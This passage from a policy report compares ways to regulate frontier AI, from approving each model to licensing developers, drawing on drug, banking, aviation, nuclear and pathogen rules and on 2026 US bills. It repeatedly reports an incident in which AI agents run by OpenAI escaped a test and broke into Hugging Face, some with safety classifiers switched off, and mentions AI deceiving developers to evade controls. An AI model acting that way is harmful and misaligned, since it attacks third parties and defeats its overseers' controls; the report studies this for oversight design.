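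Comparing ratios instead divides the credit according to how far each factor can change. In the example, both factors can change tenfold, so each gets half the credit. If excellent security could bring the chance of exposure down to 0.1%, exposure would account for two of the three tenfold reductions and get two thirds of the credit. Knowing how far each factor can change is useful to a regulator, but it doesn't establish where the risk lies.

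A regulator also needs to know what each change costs. Suppose that weakening the model would cost the company $500 million in lost sales, and that securing it properly would cost $50 million. The regulator should start with security, whether it believes the risk lies in the model or in the company. If the costs were reversed, it should start with the model.

The multiplication doesn't account for the fact that severity and exposure can change together. The skill of the agents that broke into Hugging Face, for example, increased both the harm they could do and their chance of getting out to do it. In the table, that would be a move from 0.1 straight to 10. Thieves presumably also try harder to steal a better model. A regulator therefore has reason to care about capability even if it relies mainly on the company's precautions. Greater severity can also reduce exposure, since a company that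 knows its model is dangerous may guard it more carefully.

### Who can still do something

After publishing the weights, the developer can no longer lower the chance of exposure. If that chance stays at 10%, though publication would probably raise it, the expected harm is 10 or 1, depending only on the severity. The developer can't lower the severity either, because it can't make the existing copies less capable.

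SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, seems to reflect this. It would have required developers of the largest models to be able to shut them down, but the text in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024) limits this duty to models and copies that the developer controls.

Data centers and possible victims can still reduce the risk. If dangerous capabilities spread widely, Ball and Ramakrishnan think a massive investment in making critical infrastructure more resilient would be well justified.

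It is therefore more useful to ask who can control the risk at each stage.

| Stage | What someone can still control | Who can do it |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | Whether to train the model, on what data and with what security | The developer |
| Training and internal use | Who can reach the weights, and what the model can reach | The developer |
| Just before release | Whether to release the model, and in what form | The developer, or an authority with a veto |
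| Hosted release | Filters, customers and withdrawal | The developer and the host |
| Public or stolen weights | Computing power, and the defenses of likely targets | Data centers and possible victims |

Approval just before release comes too late to prevent theft of the weights during training. But if the developer intends to publish the weights, that approval is the last chance to stop them from spreading. A company license can affect every stage except the last, after the weights have spread. Someone who thinks the risk lies entirely in the weights could therefore still favor licensing companies.

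### Four choices in one law

Suppose a town worried about large dogs passes a rule for any dog over 40 kilograms. The owner must build a fence before bringing the dog home. If the owner doesn't, the town can fine them or take the dog away.

The town has made four separate choices. The trigger is the dog's weight. The object of the duty, or what someone must put in order, is the fence. The town intervenes before the dog comes home, and the sanction is a fine or the loss of the dog. The town could have changed any of these without changing the others. For example, it could have kept the weight limit but required a training course instead of a fence, and the danger would still have come from the dog's teeth.

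Laws on frontier AI involve the same choices. Newsom signed another California bill, SB 53, in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025). The table compares SB 1047, SB 53 as enacted and the EU AI Act's rules for the most capable models.

| | Trigger | Object of the duties | Moment | Sanction |
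|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | A model trained with over 10^26 operations, at a cost above $100 million | The developer's security and safety plan, and the risk from the model | Before training, and again before use or release | A fine on the developer, limited to a share of the model's training cost |
| SB 53 | A developer that trains a model with over 10^26 operations, with most duties only for those with revenue above $500 million | The developer's safety framework, and reports on its models | At release, about every three months for internal use, and after serious incidents | A fine on the developer of up to $1 million per violation |
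| EU AI Act | A model with "high-impact capabilities" | Tests of the model, and the developer's handling of risks, incidents and security | Notice within two weeks after the model qualifies, then continuing duties | Restriction, withdrawal or recall of the model, as well as fines on the developer |

The two California texts describe the danger differently. SB 1047 is closer to the artifact view because it is about critical harms that a model causes or helps to cause. SB 53, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), is closer to the organization view because it is about the risk that a developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a model will contribute to a catastrophe. Yet both rely on the amount of computing used to train a model as a trigger, and both put the duties on the developer.

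The fines also mix model and company. For a model that cost $1 billion in computing to train, SB 1047 would have capped the developer's fine at $100 million for a first serious violation and $300 million for a later one. SB 53 caps fines at $1 million per violation, however much the model cost.

The EU also combines the two. The law presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations has high-impact capabilities, but the developer can argue that its model poses no systemic risk (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models*, 2025). Once a model qualifies, the developer must assess risks from its development, sale and use, and secure both the model and the physical infrastructure it runs on (Prighter, *Chapter 5 (Art. 51 — 56)*). The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model qualifying, or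 of learning that it will (Hannes Snellman, *Chapter V*).

The sanction, however, can apply to the model. Under *Article 93* of the EU AI Act, the European Commission may ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it. This could work well for a hosted model, but not for copies that people have already downloaded.

None of the three texts requires a company to get permission before it trains or releases a model. SB 1047 would have banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk, but the developer would have made that judgment itself, with an outside auditor checking its compliance once a year. So even if everyone agreed on where the risk lies, they would still have to decide whether to license anything. Ball and Ramakrishnan prefer rules for companies but don't commit to licensing. Their examples range from disclosure requirements to oversight as intensive as that of nuclear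 power plants.

### Why the trigger may have to be something else

Even someone who is sure that the danger lies in a model's abilities may have good reasons, including timing, not to use those abilities as the trigger for regulation. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) recommend starting with a trigger that fits the law's purpose. But they point out that a developer can estimate a model's training compute before training, can test its abilities only afterward, and can measure its effect on the public only once people are using it.

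A rule about security during training has to take effect before the finished model can be tested, even if its only purpose is to stop thieves from getting a model with dangerous abilities.

Another reason, Ball and Ramakrishnan warn, is that developers would have an incentive not to look for dangerous abilities if finding one brought them under strict regulation. A law meant to protect people from dangerous models could then leave everyone knowing less about them. Ball and Ramakrishnan would rather have facts about the company trigger regulation. But they also think it could be sensible, as an intermediate step, for a model to trigger duties that cover all the company's activities. SB 53 comes fairly close to this.

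A law with a sensible trigger can still fail to cover an incident when it happens. SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. Most of the incidents it lists involve death, injury or a catastrophe, and the break-in at Hugging Face caused none of these. The list also includes a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, but only outside tests designed to bring out such behavior, and only if this materially raises the risk of a catastrophe. The break-in might have met that description, but this isn't obvious.

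The EU's rules, which apply when a developer places a model on the market, have a different gap. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says this can include internal use, if the use is essential to a product or service for others or affects people's rights. A research model that meets neither condition may fall outside the rules. The research model behind most of the attack on Hugging Face might have been an example, since OpenAI never meant to release it.

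### Drugs and banks

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves each new medicine for particular uses. Bank regulators charter a bank and examine it regularly for as long as it operates, but they don't usually approve each loan or account.

Ball and Ramakrishnan use drug development and banking to explain when it makes sense to regulate a company and not just its products. They argue that drug development is slow and changes little from year to year, and that once a pill has left the factory, its maker usually can't make it more dangerous. But a bank provides its services continuously, and a failure in its processes can turn a safe product into a risky one overnight. They think frontier AI is much more like banking.

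Silicon Valley Bank, for example, put much of its customers' money into bonds backed by the US government, which are among the safest investments. But many of the bonds would not be repaid for years, while customers could withdraw their money at any time. When interest rates rose, the bonds lost value. In March 2023, customers tried to withdraw $42 billion in one day, and the bank failed the next day. Nobody could have found the problem by inspecting each bond separately, because it came from the bank's decision to buy them with customers' deposits.

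The same case is a warning about supervision, because the bank failed despite having a charter and regular examinations. Examiners had noticed some of its weaknesses but had not made it fix them in time. The bank also had about $209 billion in assets, below the $250 billion at which, as Bommasani and colleagues note, a US bank counts as systemically important and faces heightened scrutiny.

Medicines fit the contrast less neatly, because drug approval is the standard example of product approval but includes a good deal of supervision of the company. A company applying to the FDA has to describe how and where it will make the drug. Inspectors may visit the factory before the FDA decides, and they can return afterward. Under US law, a drug counts as adulterated if the factory doesn't follow good manufacturing practice, even if nobody can find anything wrong with the drug itself.

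Ball and Ramakrishnan are right about a pill already in the bottle, but the next batch could be different. In 2012, a pharmacy in Massachusetts sent out steroid injections contaminated with fungus, and more than 60 people died. Pharmacies that mix their own drugs don't need FDA approval for each one, but approving this steroid would not have helped. Doctors had used it for decades, and the danger came from the dirty conditions in which the pharmacy made it.

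Frontier AI can resemble either the drug industry or banking, depending on how a model is released. An open-weight model is like a drug that has left the factory, because the developer's later conduct can't make the released copies safer or more dangerous. Unlike a drug, though, the model is easy for anyone who has it to copy or change. A check before release is therefore very valuable. A hosted model is more like a bank. The developer can change the model's filters, customers or weights at any time, so a single check could soon be out of date.

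The source of a risk therefore mostly helps a regulator decide when to intervene. If the danger depends on what a company keeps doing, someone has to keep checking. That could mean monthly inspections of either the company's models or its offices.

### Aircraft and nuclear plants

American aviation rules cover both the aircraft and its operator. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issues a type certificate for an aircraft's design and a production certificate to a manufacturer that can reliably build to that design. Airlines need a separate operating certificate.

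Boeing's 737 MAX shows why the FAA needs more than one kind of approval. In 2018 and 2019, two of the planes crashed and killed 346 people after flight-control software repeatedly pushed their noses down. The software was part of the approved design, so the FAA grounded the 737 MAX in the United States, even though no American airline had crashed one. In January 2024, a panel blew off another 737 MAX in flight because workers had not put back the bolts that held it in place. This fault came from the factory, and the FAA grounded similar planes for inspection and also limited how many new ones Boeing could build.

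Approving a model would be like certifying an aircraft design, and licensing the company that runs it would be like certifying an airline. That company may not be the developer, as when Microsoft hosts a model that OpenAI trained. A model needs nothing like a production certificate, because every copy of the weights is identical.

Nuclear regulators review a reactor's design separately from the site where a company will use it. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission can certify a standard design so that later applicants don't have to reargue the same technical questions. To build a reactor with a certified design, a company still needs a license for a particular site. The Commission considers earthquakes, floods, emergency plans and whether the company is competent to run the plant.

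Japan's earthquake of March 2011 shows that an inspector can't predict a reactor's safety from its design alone, because the site can matter a great deal. The tsunami flooded the Fukushima Daiichi plant and knocked out the power for cooling, and three reactors melted down. Onagawa, a plant with similar reactors, was closer to the epicenter, but it stood on higher ground and shut down safely.

Ball and Ramakrishnan's most demanding example of rules for companies is nuclear regulation, with its site licenses, constant inspections, security clearances for staff and training for operators. Their description is accurate, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission also examines the reactor design in great detail, so nuclear power is at least as good an example of regulating both the company and the technology.

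### A hazard that people can copy

Dangerous pathogens are the closest comparison, because people can copy them too. Someone who steals a vial of anthrax bacteria can grow more, and the laboratory can't undo the theft by improving its security afterward.

Under the US Select Agent Program, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and the Department of Agriculture keep a list of dangerous pathogens and toxins. The rules apply because of the hazard a laboratory holds, but most of the duties concern the laboratory and its staff. A laboratory generally has to register before it can keep anything on the list, and the FBI vets the people who will have access. The laboratory needs approval before it sends a sample elsewhere, and must report any theft, loss or release. It can lose its registration if it breaks the rules, and a person who keeps a listed pathogen illegally can go to prison.

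The artifact view is right about anthrax, since the bacteria are deadly whoever owns them. Still, the government responded to that risk by registering laboratories and vetting people.

Congress has also changed the rules when the source of the danger had not changed. In 1995, a man in Ohio posed as a laboratory and obtained plague bacteria by mail. The following year, Congress ordered controls on transfers of listed pathogens. After someone mailed anthrax spores to politicians and journalists in 2001, killing five people, Congress extended the rules to anyone who keeps these pathogens and to the individuals who handle them. The FBI later concluded that the sender was a scientist at an Army laboratory, though he died before any trial. If that is right, the transfer controls could not have stopped him, because he already had access to the bacteria.

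Registration doesn't guarantee competence. In 2015, the Defense Department discovered that an Army laboratory in Utah had spent years shipping live anthrax that it thought it had killed.

A similar program for AI would face two problems that the pathogen program mostly avoids. The agencies must review their list at least every two years, which is reasonable for bacteria, but a list of dangerous models would go out of date much faster, especially if open-weight models stay only months behind the best closed ones. The agencies also could not list a model by name until someone had trained it, so a program that relied on such a list would not protect the weights during training.

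The more serious problem is that weights are information. The genetic sequences of many listed pathogens are public, and the program doesn't try to control who reads them. It can concentrate on physical samples because turning a sequence into a living pathogen takes skill and a laboratory. But someone who downloads a model's weights already has the dangerous thing and can run it on rented computers.

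The program oversees a few hundred laboratories. To treat a published model the same way, the government would have to register everyone who kept a copy. Ball and Ramakrishnan mention strict limits on possessing and using powerful models as a conceivable response if very dangerous capabilities become widespread. But they think such limits would seriously threaten personal liberty, and doubt the limits would work without intensive international cooperation.

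## Approving each model

A government can't realistically register everyone who keeps a copy of a published model, but it could check the model before anyone has a copy. That is the attraction of per-model approval. For it to work well, four things have to be mostly true:

1. The hazard is in the weights and stays much the same after approval.
2. Tests can find it in the time available.
3. It matters mainly after release.
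4. The authority can tell one model from the next.

Even if the artifact view is right that the danger lies in the model, a scheme for approving each model could still fail.

### A release that nobody can undo

Approval makes most sense before an open-weight release, because the developer can't correct a mistake afterward. The value of a review is roughly:

value = P(model is dangerous) × P(tests catch it) × harm avoided − cost of delay

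To illustrate with invented figures, suppose there is a 5% chance that a model is dangerous, a month-long review would catch half of such models, and the delay costs $100 million. If publishing the weights of a dangerous model would do $20 billion of harm, the review prevents $500 million of harm on average and is worth the delay. If the developer instead hosts the model and would notice the problem and withdraw it after $1 billion of harm, the same review prevents only $25 million on average, which is less than the delay costs. But a hosted model that could do $20 billion of harm before anyone noticed would deserve the same review as an open one.

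Open release also makes the fourth assumption easier to satisfy. A published file doesn't change, so the authority can record a digital fingerprint of the version it tested and check that the developer published the same version.

The first assumption is harder. The authority has to test what attackers could turn the model into, as OpenAI tried to do with gpt-oss, and allow for scaffolding nobody has written yet. New scaffolding added 37 points to Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3. If new scaffolding similarly improved a hosted model's hacking ability, the developer could add filters or limit access. But the decision to approve an open model has to remain right for as long as people might use the weights, so a cautious authority would refuse some models that seem safe today, and it would have to guess how large a safety margin to leave.

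An American authority also has no power over most of the leading open-weight developers. Moonshot, DeepSeek and Z.AI are Chinese, and they could keep publishing models regardless of what Washington decided. The authority might stop American data centers from offering their models, but a criminal could still download the weights. Refusing to approve an American company's open model therefore achieves little unless that model is well ahead of every open model already available in a dangerous skill.

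### Which models need approval

An approval law needs a threshold so that an authority doesn't have to examine every chatbot, and the usual choice is training compute. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that no research had shown models trained with more than 10^26 operations to be especially dangerous. Most supporters of California's SB 1047 defended that threshold as a rough way to catch the generation of models after GPT-4. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept rough proxies in general, since the law uses them all the time, but they think this one is getting worse.

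Their main example is o1-mini, which OpenAI released in September 2024, the same month SB 1047 was vetoed. The model was small and almost certainly fell below the bill's threshold, but it reasoned at length before answering and could beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics. A few months later, another small model, o3-mini, matched the full-size o1 in both subjects.

Models like these also do better when they use more computing power to answer, and a training threshold can't measure that. In AISI's later hacking tests, a larger computing budget produced a six- or sevenfold gain without further training. A law could try to count the computing power a model uses when it answers, but then whether the model needed approval would depend on how much a customer was willing to spend.

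What counts as training is unclear. Developers once used about 99% of a model's training compute to teach it to predict text, and the rest to shape its behavior afterward. By 2025, industry observers estimated that the later stage took 10% to 20%, and many expected that share to grow. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether the total should include the compute used to generate artificial training data, or to repeat part of a run that crashed.

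Suppose a developer uses 8 × 10^25 operations for a model's final run, another 1.2 × 10^25 to repeat a section that crashed, and 1.5 × 10^25 to generate practice problems. Counting only one of these extras leaves the model below the 10^26 threshold, but counting both brings the same model to 1.07 × 10^26, so the developer needs approval.

Ball and Ramakrishnan also imagine a developer using a regulated model to discover a more efficient design, then using it to train a model below the threshold. Lawmakers would have to decide whether the new model needs approval because of where its design came from. They accept that such questions have answers, but worry that regulators would have to keep revising the answers, that states would choose different ones, and that companies would aim to stay just below the threshold.

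A fixed compute threshold can also sort models badly. GPT-4 is above the EU's threshold of 10^25 training operations, while the newer gpt-oss-120b is below it despite being more capable.

Still, a threshold that only decides which models to examine doesn't have to be very accurate, because including a harmless model only leads to an unnecessary review. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect the most powerful models of the next few years to exceed whatever line lawmakers draw today, so the threshold would cover those, along with a growing number of models that are no longer at the frontier. It could also miss a dangerous model, which the EU partly addresses by letting the European Commission designate models below its line. Compute is a tolerable first filter for the largest models, but a poor way to decide that a small one needs no review.

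### When a changed model is a new one

Daniel Carpenter, a Harvard political scientist known for his work on the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and Carson Ezell considered how well approval regulation would suit frontier AI in *An FDA for AI?* (2024). They define approval regulation as a system that requires experiments and makes the government's permission depend at least partly on them. They think a simple version would fit frontier AI badly, partly because the product is hard to define, the harms are deeply uncertain, the risks can spread, and many organizations are involved in building and using a model. They still expect better tests and experience with other AI rules to overcome some of these problems.

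On the point about definition, Ball and Ramakrishnan add that developers often create a model by fine-tuning, combining or scaffolding older ones, and that a law can't sensibly demand a full set of disclosures after every small adjustment. Ball describes almost weekly updates. If each needed a 30-day review, about four more would be waiting when the first review finished.

Each of the obvious definitions goes wrong somewhere:

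| What makes a model new | Needless reviews | Changes it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Any change to the weights | Weekly fixes | Better scaffolding around the same weights |
| A new product name | Fable and Mythos, which share their weights | An upgrade under the old name |
| A large gain in ability | Few | A change in what the model tends to do |

The third definition is the best of these, but the authority needs to know which earlier version to compare each update with. Suppose a developer makes 20 updates, each improving a model's score on a hacking test by 1%, and the law requires a new review after a gain of 5%. If the authority compares each version with the one before, it never reviews the model again, even though the final score is 22% higher. If it compares each version with the last one it approved, the fifth update triggers a review.

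Supporters of approval have a more practical reply, based on how the FDA treats medical devices. In 2022, Congress allowed the FDA to approve a plan for future changes along with the device. A company that sells software for reading scans, for example, can describe how it will retrain the software and what tests the new version must pass. If the FDA approves the plan, the company can make those changes without applying again.

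An AI developer could do much the same, though the plan would be harder to write. Software for reading scans does a narrow task, and the company can measure how often it gets the answer right. A general-purpose model has thousands of uses, and an update might make it worse at one that nobody thought to test. Approval would also depend heavily on the developer's conduct, because the authority would be relying on the developer to run the agreed tests and report the results honestly.

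Ball and Ramakrishnan would avoid the definition. They suggest that a developer report at regular intervals on any major new capabilities or dangerous propensities in its models, and also disclose any major decision likely to bring a large gain in capability or a serious risk, whether or not it calls the result a new model. This is a sensible way to organize disclosure, but it doesn't solve the problem for approval, because an authority needs to know what it is approving.

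### What tests can find before a deadline

Tests reveal a model's capabilities better than its rare behaviors. One successful attack on a test network proves that the model can carry out such an attack. A clean record is much weaker evidence, and its strength depends on the number of runs.

In AISI's simulated supply-chain test, Astra completed an attack in 29.2% of runs, so a tester who ran it 20 times would almost certainly see at least one. Sol completed an attack in 6.3% of runs, so the tester would see none in 20 runs about 27% of the time. If a model behaved well in 100 runs, its true rate of misbehavior could still be as high as 3%, at 95% confidence. Showing that the rate was below 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 clean runs. A typical successful attack on AISI's Zero Energy network cost $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra. At that price, 30,000 runs would cost about $5 million.

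A frontier developer can afford that and could do the runs at the same time. It is harder to make 30,000 test tasks realistic enough that the model doesn't recognize them as tests, and to work out what happened in each. Nat Purser, who works for a group that supports mandatory audits of frontier developers, said in AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) that oversight gets harder as models become more powerful.

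Staffing is another limit. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) concludes that a blueprint for federal testing would bind developers only "in proportion to CAISI's capacity". CAISI is the government's AI testing center. The institute notes that the blueprint relies on private assessors, which would mean building an industry from scratch. It thinks the government might do the job faster and more independently, since there are only about five frontier developers to examine.

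The consequences of understaffing depend on what the law requires when the agency misses its deadline. A slow agency lets dangerous models out if developers may release any model the government hasn't blocked, and holds up safe ones if developers must wait for approval. Requiring approval protects the public better from a rare disaster, but it also gives the agency's managers, and the president who appoints them, a good deal of power over the companies.

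### Washington controls releases without a licensing law

In 2026, the US government came close to approving individual models, though Congress had passed no law setting up such a system. President Trump signed an executive order on AI on 2 June. That week, two members of Congress, one from each party, wrote in Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that the order asked developers to submit frontier models voluntarily for a 30-day review. According to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), the order stated that the relevant section did not authorize any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models.

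Ten days later, on 12 June, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic took both offline until 1 July. Mandiner's *Kikapcsolási jogot adnának az amerikai kormánynak a mesterséges intelligencia fölött* (2026) reports that Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, said the department had acted because of the models' hacking abilities. He called its use of an export law awkward. The department may have had other reasons for acting.

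It seems fair to call this use of export controls awkward. They exist mainly to keep sensitive goods and technology away from certain foreign countries and people. They don't set a safety standard that a model must meet before Americans can use it, yet in this case Americans lost access too. The action also applied to Fable, the version with more safeguards, so the government evidently didn't think those safeguards were enough.

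OpenAI was the next company to launch a major model. On 26 June, it released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, whose identities it had shared with the government, and said the government had requested the limited release. Sam Altman called the limited release "bad news" and said OpenAI had planned to open the model to everyone that day. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

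The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, calls this a de facto licensing system. It argues that after the action against Anthropic, no developer could treat a government request as optional. In this report's terms, the system is closer to per-model approval than to firm licensing, because the government was deciding on particular models. In early August, the administration reportedly completed its "voluntary framework" for frontier models but did not publish it.

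The charge is mostly right about GPT-5.6, since OpenAI changed its launch at the government's request and waited until the government agreed. It is less certain that OpenAI acted out of fear, which the think tank infers from the timing. A company might also cooperate because it shares the government's worries or wants it as a customer. The think tank also calls the export controls a "stark contradiction" of the June order. They did contradict its spirit, but the order only avoided creating a licensing power in one section, and the government kept the powers it already had under other laws.

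The Center for American Progress accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, and that a president may need to restrict a dangerous model temporarily. It mainly objects to the secrecy. It warns that if the rules aren't public, a president could give one political party early access to a model before an election, or hold back one company's model while allowing a competitor's. It wants Congress to require disclosure and let companies challenge decisions in court.

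Secrecy also makes it hard to tell whether the review did any good. Twelve days passed between GPT-5.6's limited launch and the reported clearance, and the public doesn't know what the government tested or what would have made it refuse. In May, when the order was still a proposal, Hatheway (2026) objected in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* that reviewing a model "without consequence" is not meaningful oversight. By July, the review did have consequences, but they followed no published standard.

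Three days after the reported clearance, OpenAI's agents began breaking into Hugging Face. The attack came mainly from a model nobody was going to release, so a check before release could not have stopped it. A small share of the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol with its usual classifiers switched off, but this doesn't prove that the government was wrong to clear GPT-5.6 for the public.

### Two bills for checking models before release

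Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, announced the MONITOR Act on 3 December 2026 (Targeted News Service). The bill would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced AI model, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). A new regulator in the Commerce Department would set up the evaluations, and independent organizations would carry them out. Hashim, Irwin and Ford think the bill would in effect make the administration's current practice official.

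Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, introduced the American AI Security Act in September. The bill would give the National Security Agency (NSA) full access to the most powerful models before new versions come out, according to New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public*. The agency would check whether each model could help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a chemical, biological or radiological weapon. It would have 30 days for the review and could extend it once by another 30.

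| | MONITOR Act | American AI Security Act |
|---|---|---|
| Moment | Before release | Before the release of a new version |
| Who examines the model | Independent organizations | The NSA |
| What the developer needs | Approval | A national security review |

The NSA knows a great deal about hacking and can use classified information about threats. But it asks about misuse, so it covers the artifact view's concern with capability and leaves out propensity. An agency that checked only whether a model could help with cyberattacks and weapons might have had no reason to object to GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI shelved because it didn't reliably stay within its limits.

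The effect of Gottheimer's bill also depends on what counts as a new version. If the term is read strictly, the NSA could receive an update from each developer almost every week, but if it is read loosely, a developer could improve a model for months without another review.

The practical difference between a review and an approval is what happens after a bad result. MONITOR would keep the model off the market until the developer got approval. New Jersey 101.5 doesn't report what would follow if the NSA found a danger. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators were working on a third possibility in September, a power to block unsafe models along with a legal duty of care for developers. That draft would also have overridden state AI laws. Hashim and colleagues say MONITOR would not override stronger state laws.

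Both MONITOR and Gottheimer's bill place the check at release. Schiff has also been worried about earlier stages. In October, he told a conference that the country needed monitors to make sure frontier models are "developing safely", according to MeriTalk's *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight*. On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further and proposed mandatory risk assessments before a company trains an advanced model or uses it internally, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). He also suggested a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a powerful new model to develop its successor.

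Requiring approval before internal use, rather than before release, would answer much of the objection about timing, and the authority could still approve each model separately. If approval were required before training, there would be no finished weights to test. The authority would have to judge the developer's plans, its security and its record with earlier models, which is very close to licensing the firm.

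MONITOR is unlikely to become law soon. The current Congress ends in early January, so Schiff would have to reintroduce the bill. Democrats will then hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Those majorities are comfortable but well short of the two thirds needed in each chamber to override a veto, and AP describes Trump as hostile to anything that might hold the industry back.

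### A shutdown power that might miss the break-in

The AI Kill Switch Act would let companies release models without approval but give the government a way to stop those models. Lieu and Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack on Hugging Face. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) explains that companies would have to remain able to shut down their systems and report serious incidents within 15 days. The Department of Homeland Security could then order a slowdown or shutdown. A company that defied an emergency order would face a penalty of up to $20 million a day.

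The bill applies to a system only if the computing used to train it cost more than $100 million and a company that offers it to others earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. To be reportable, an incident must also happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". (Red-teaming means attacking a system, or provoking it to misbehave, to find its weaknesses.) Broadband Breakfast points out that the break-in began during such a test, with a model that OpenAI had not released.

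The research model behind most of the attack would probably fall outside the bill, because OpenAI had no customers for it. GPT-5.6 Sol was on sale, but it was too new to have earned anything in 2025. It would meet the revenue test only if "system" meant something broader, such as ChatGPT as a whole. The problem of defining a new model arises again here, and it could exempt every new model for its first months, when people know least about it.

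The exemption for tests is less clear. OpenAI was running a structured test, but Hugging Face had not agreed to take part in one. The government could argue that the incident was no longer part of the test once the agents went outside it, and OpenAI could reply that the agents were still working on their assigned tasks.

Even if the bill had applied, a shutdown order would probably have come too late, because OpenAI didn't connect its agents with the break-in until a week after it ended. An order could still have stopped further attacks, but by then OpenAI was already shutting down the tests itself, so faster detection would have helped more.

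Exempting tests makes sense because developers deliberately provoke bad behavior in them, and a company that had to report every simulated attack, or feared a shutdown over one, might test less. But the bill could limit the exemption to incidents whose effects stay inside the test. If it also covered models that a company uses only internally, an attack like the one on Hugging Face would count.

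## Licensing and supervising the developer

Under a licensing law, OpenAI as a company would need a license to train frontier models, whether or not it planned to sell them, and would have to meet conditions on how it trained, tested and guarded them. A law about models on sale would not have covered most of what went wrong at OpenAI before the break-in at Hugging Face.

The organization view supports licensing because, if the danger comes from what developers keep doing, someone should keep checking what they do. Even if that view is right, licensing can work only if a few companies account for most of the danger, since no agency could closely supervise thousands. Supervisors must also be able to tell good conduct from bad, and companies must believe that the government would take a license away.

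### What a license could require

A license can protect the weights during training and govern a model that the company doesn't release, which approving a finished model can't do. The table applies four possible license conditions to events at OpenAI over the summer.

| Condition of the license | What it might have changed |
|---|---|
| Security standards for internal systems | OpenAI might have replaced the shared software store before agents learned to exploit it |
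| Rules for internal use | Someone would have had to check the sandbox before the research model ran hacking tests in it |
| Incident reports within three days | A supervisor would have heard by 30 June about the scanning that staff found on 27 June, 11 days before the break-in began |
| Staff vetting | Nothing, because no employee meant any harm |

Incident reporting looks the most useful here. The staff who investigated the scanning knew that agents had a message board, but the people who later ran the response did not. A supervisor who had the report might have asked about the message board. The supervisor might also have filed it without acting on it, as bank examiners did with some of the weaknesses they noticed at Silicon Valley Bank.

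Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a developer that uses a powerful model internally to make money on the financial markets. The risk would depend partly on the model and partly on the company's trading strategy, its staff and any other software it connected to the model. A rule requiring approval before release would not cover this model, because the company would never release it.

Congress could impose these conditions by ordinary law, without a license, and fine companies that ignore them. Under a license, a company also has to show that it is ready before it starts, and it can lose the right to continue.

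Ball and Ramakrishnan do not commit to licensing, and they leave open what the law should require of the companies it covers. Their intermediate options include a chief risk officer who reports to the board and independent auditors for the company's riskiest decisions. They add that they may disagree with each other about the details.

Anyone who accepts the case for covering companies still needs a separate argument for licensing them. The best one is probably that fines come too late. A developer with $5 billion in assets that caused $20 billion of damage would go bankrupt long before it had paid in full, and its managers would know this when they decided how much to spend on safety.

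### A billion dollars a year

Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample trigger would cover any developer that spent more than $1 billion on AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. Only work on broadly capable models would count, so a company that spent the money on software for reading X-rays would be exempt. They present the figure as an illustration. A law could use a different sum, count only spending on computing, or combine several tests.

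A legal trigger based on a developer's total spending avoids some of the problems with one based on training compute. OpenAI's o1-mini was probably too small to meet a compute threshold, but a law triggered by OpenAI's spending would cover everything the company made. Frontier companies also change more slowly than their models, so lawmakers would need to revise the trigger less often. A high spending threshold would spare startups and let the government's few experts focus on the companies that matter most. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, a sponsor of the act makes the same argument for sparing smaller companies.

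The obvious way to evade the spending threshold is to split the company. A developer could divide $1.5 billion of research among three subsidiaries, so that each spends $500 million and none reaches the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that the law has long dealt with this trick. Banking rules treat companies under common control as one, labor law does much the same for businesses that operate as a single enterprise, and courts sometimes hold owners responsible for what a shell company does. Ball and Ramakrishnan also expect evasion to be unusually easy to spot in AI, because so few companies could plausibly be at the frontier. They estimate that there are five to ten in the United States.

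This is a good answer to deliberate evasion. Honest accounting could be harder, since a data center may serve customers during the day and train a new model at night, and someone has to decide how much of the cost counts as research. A spending threshold therefore raises some of the same questions of definition as a compute threshold. But these questions matter only to companies near the line, and a developer that spends $10 billion a year is over it however its accountants allocate electricity costs.

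Under the U.S. House of Representatives' July text of the FRONTIER Act, a "large" developer must have trained, or started to train, a model above a compute threshold. Together with its affiliates, it must also have spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous 36 months and taken in more than $50 million in revenue. The spending threshold averages about $333 million a year, which makes it three times as strict as the one Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest.

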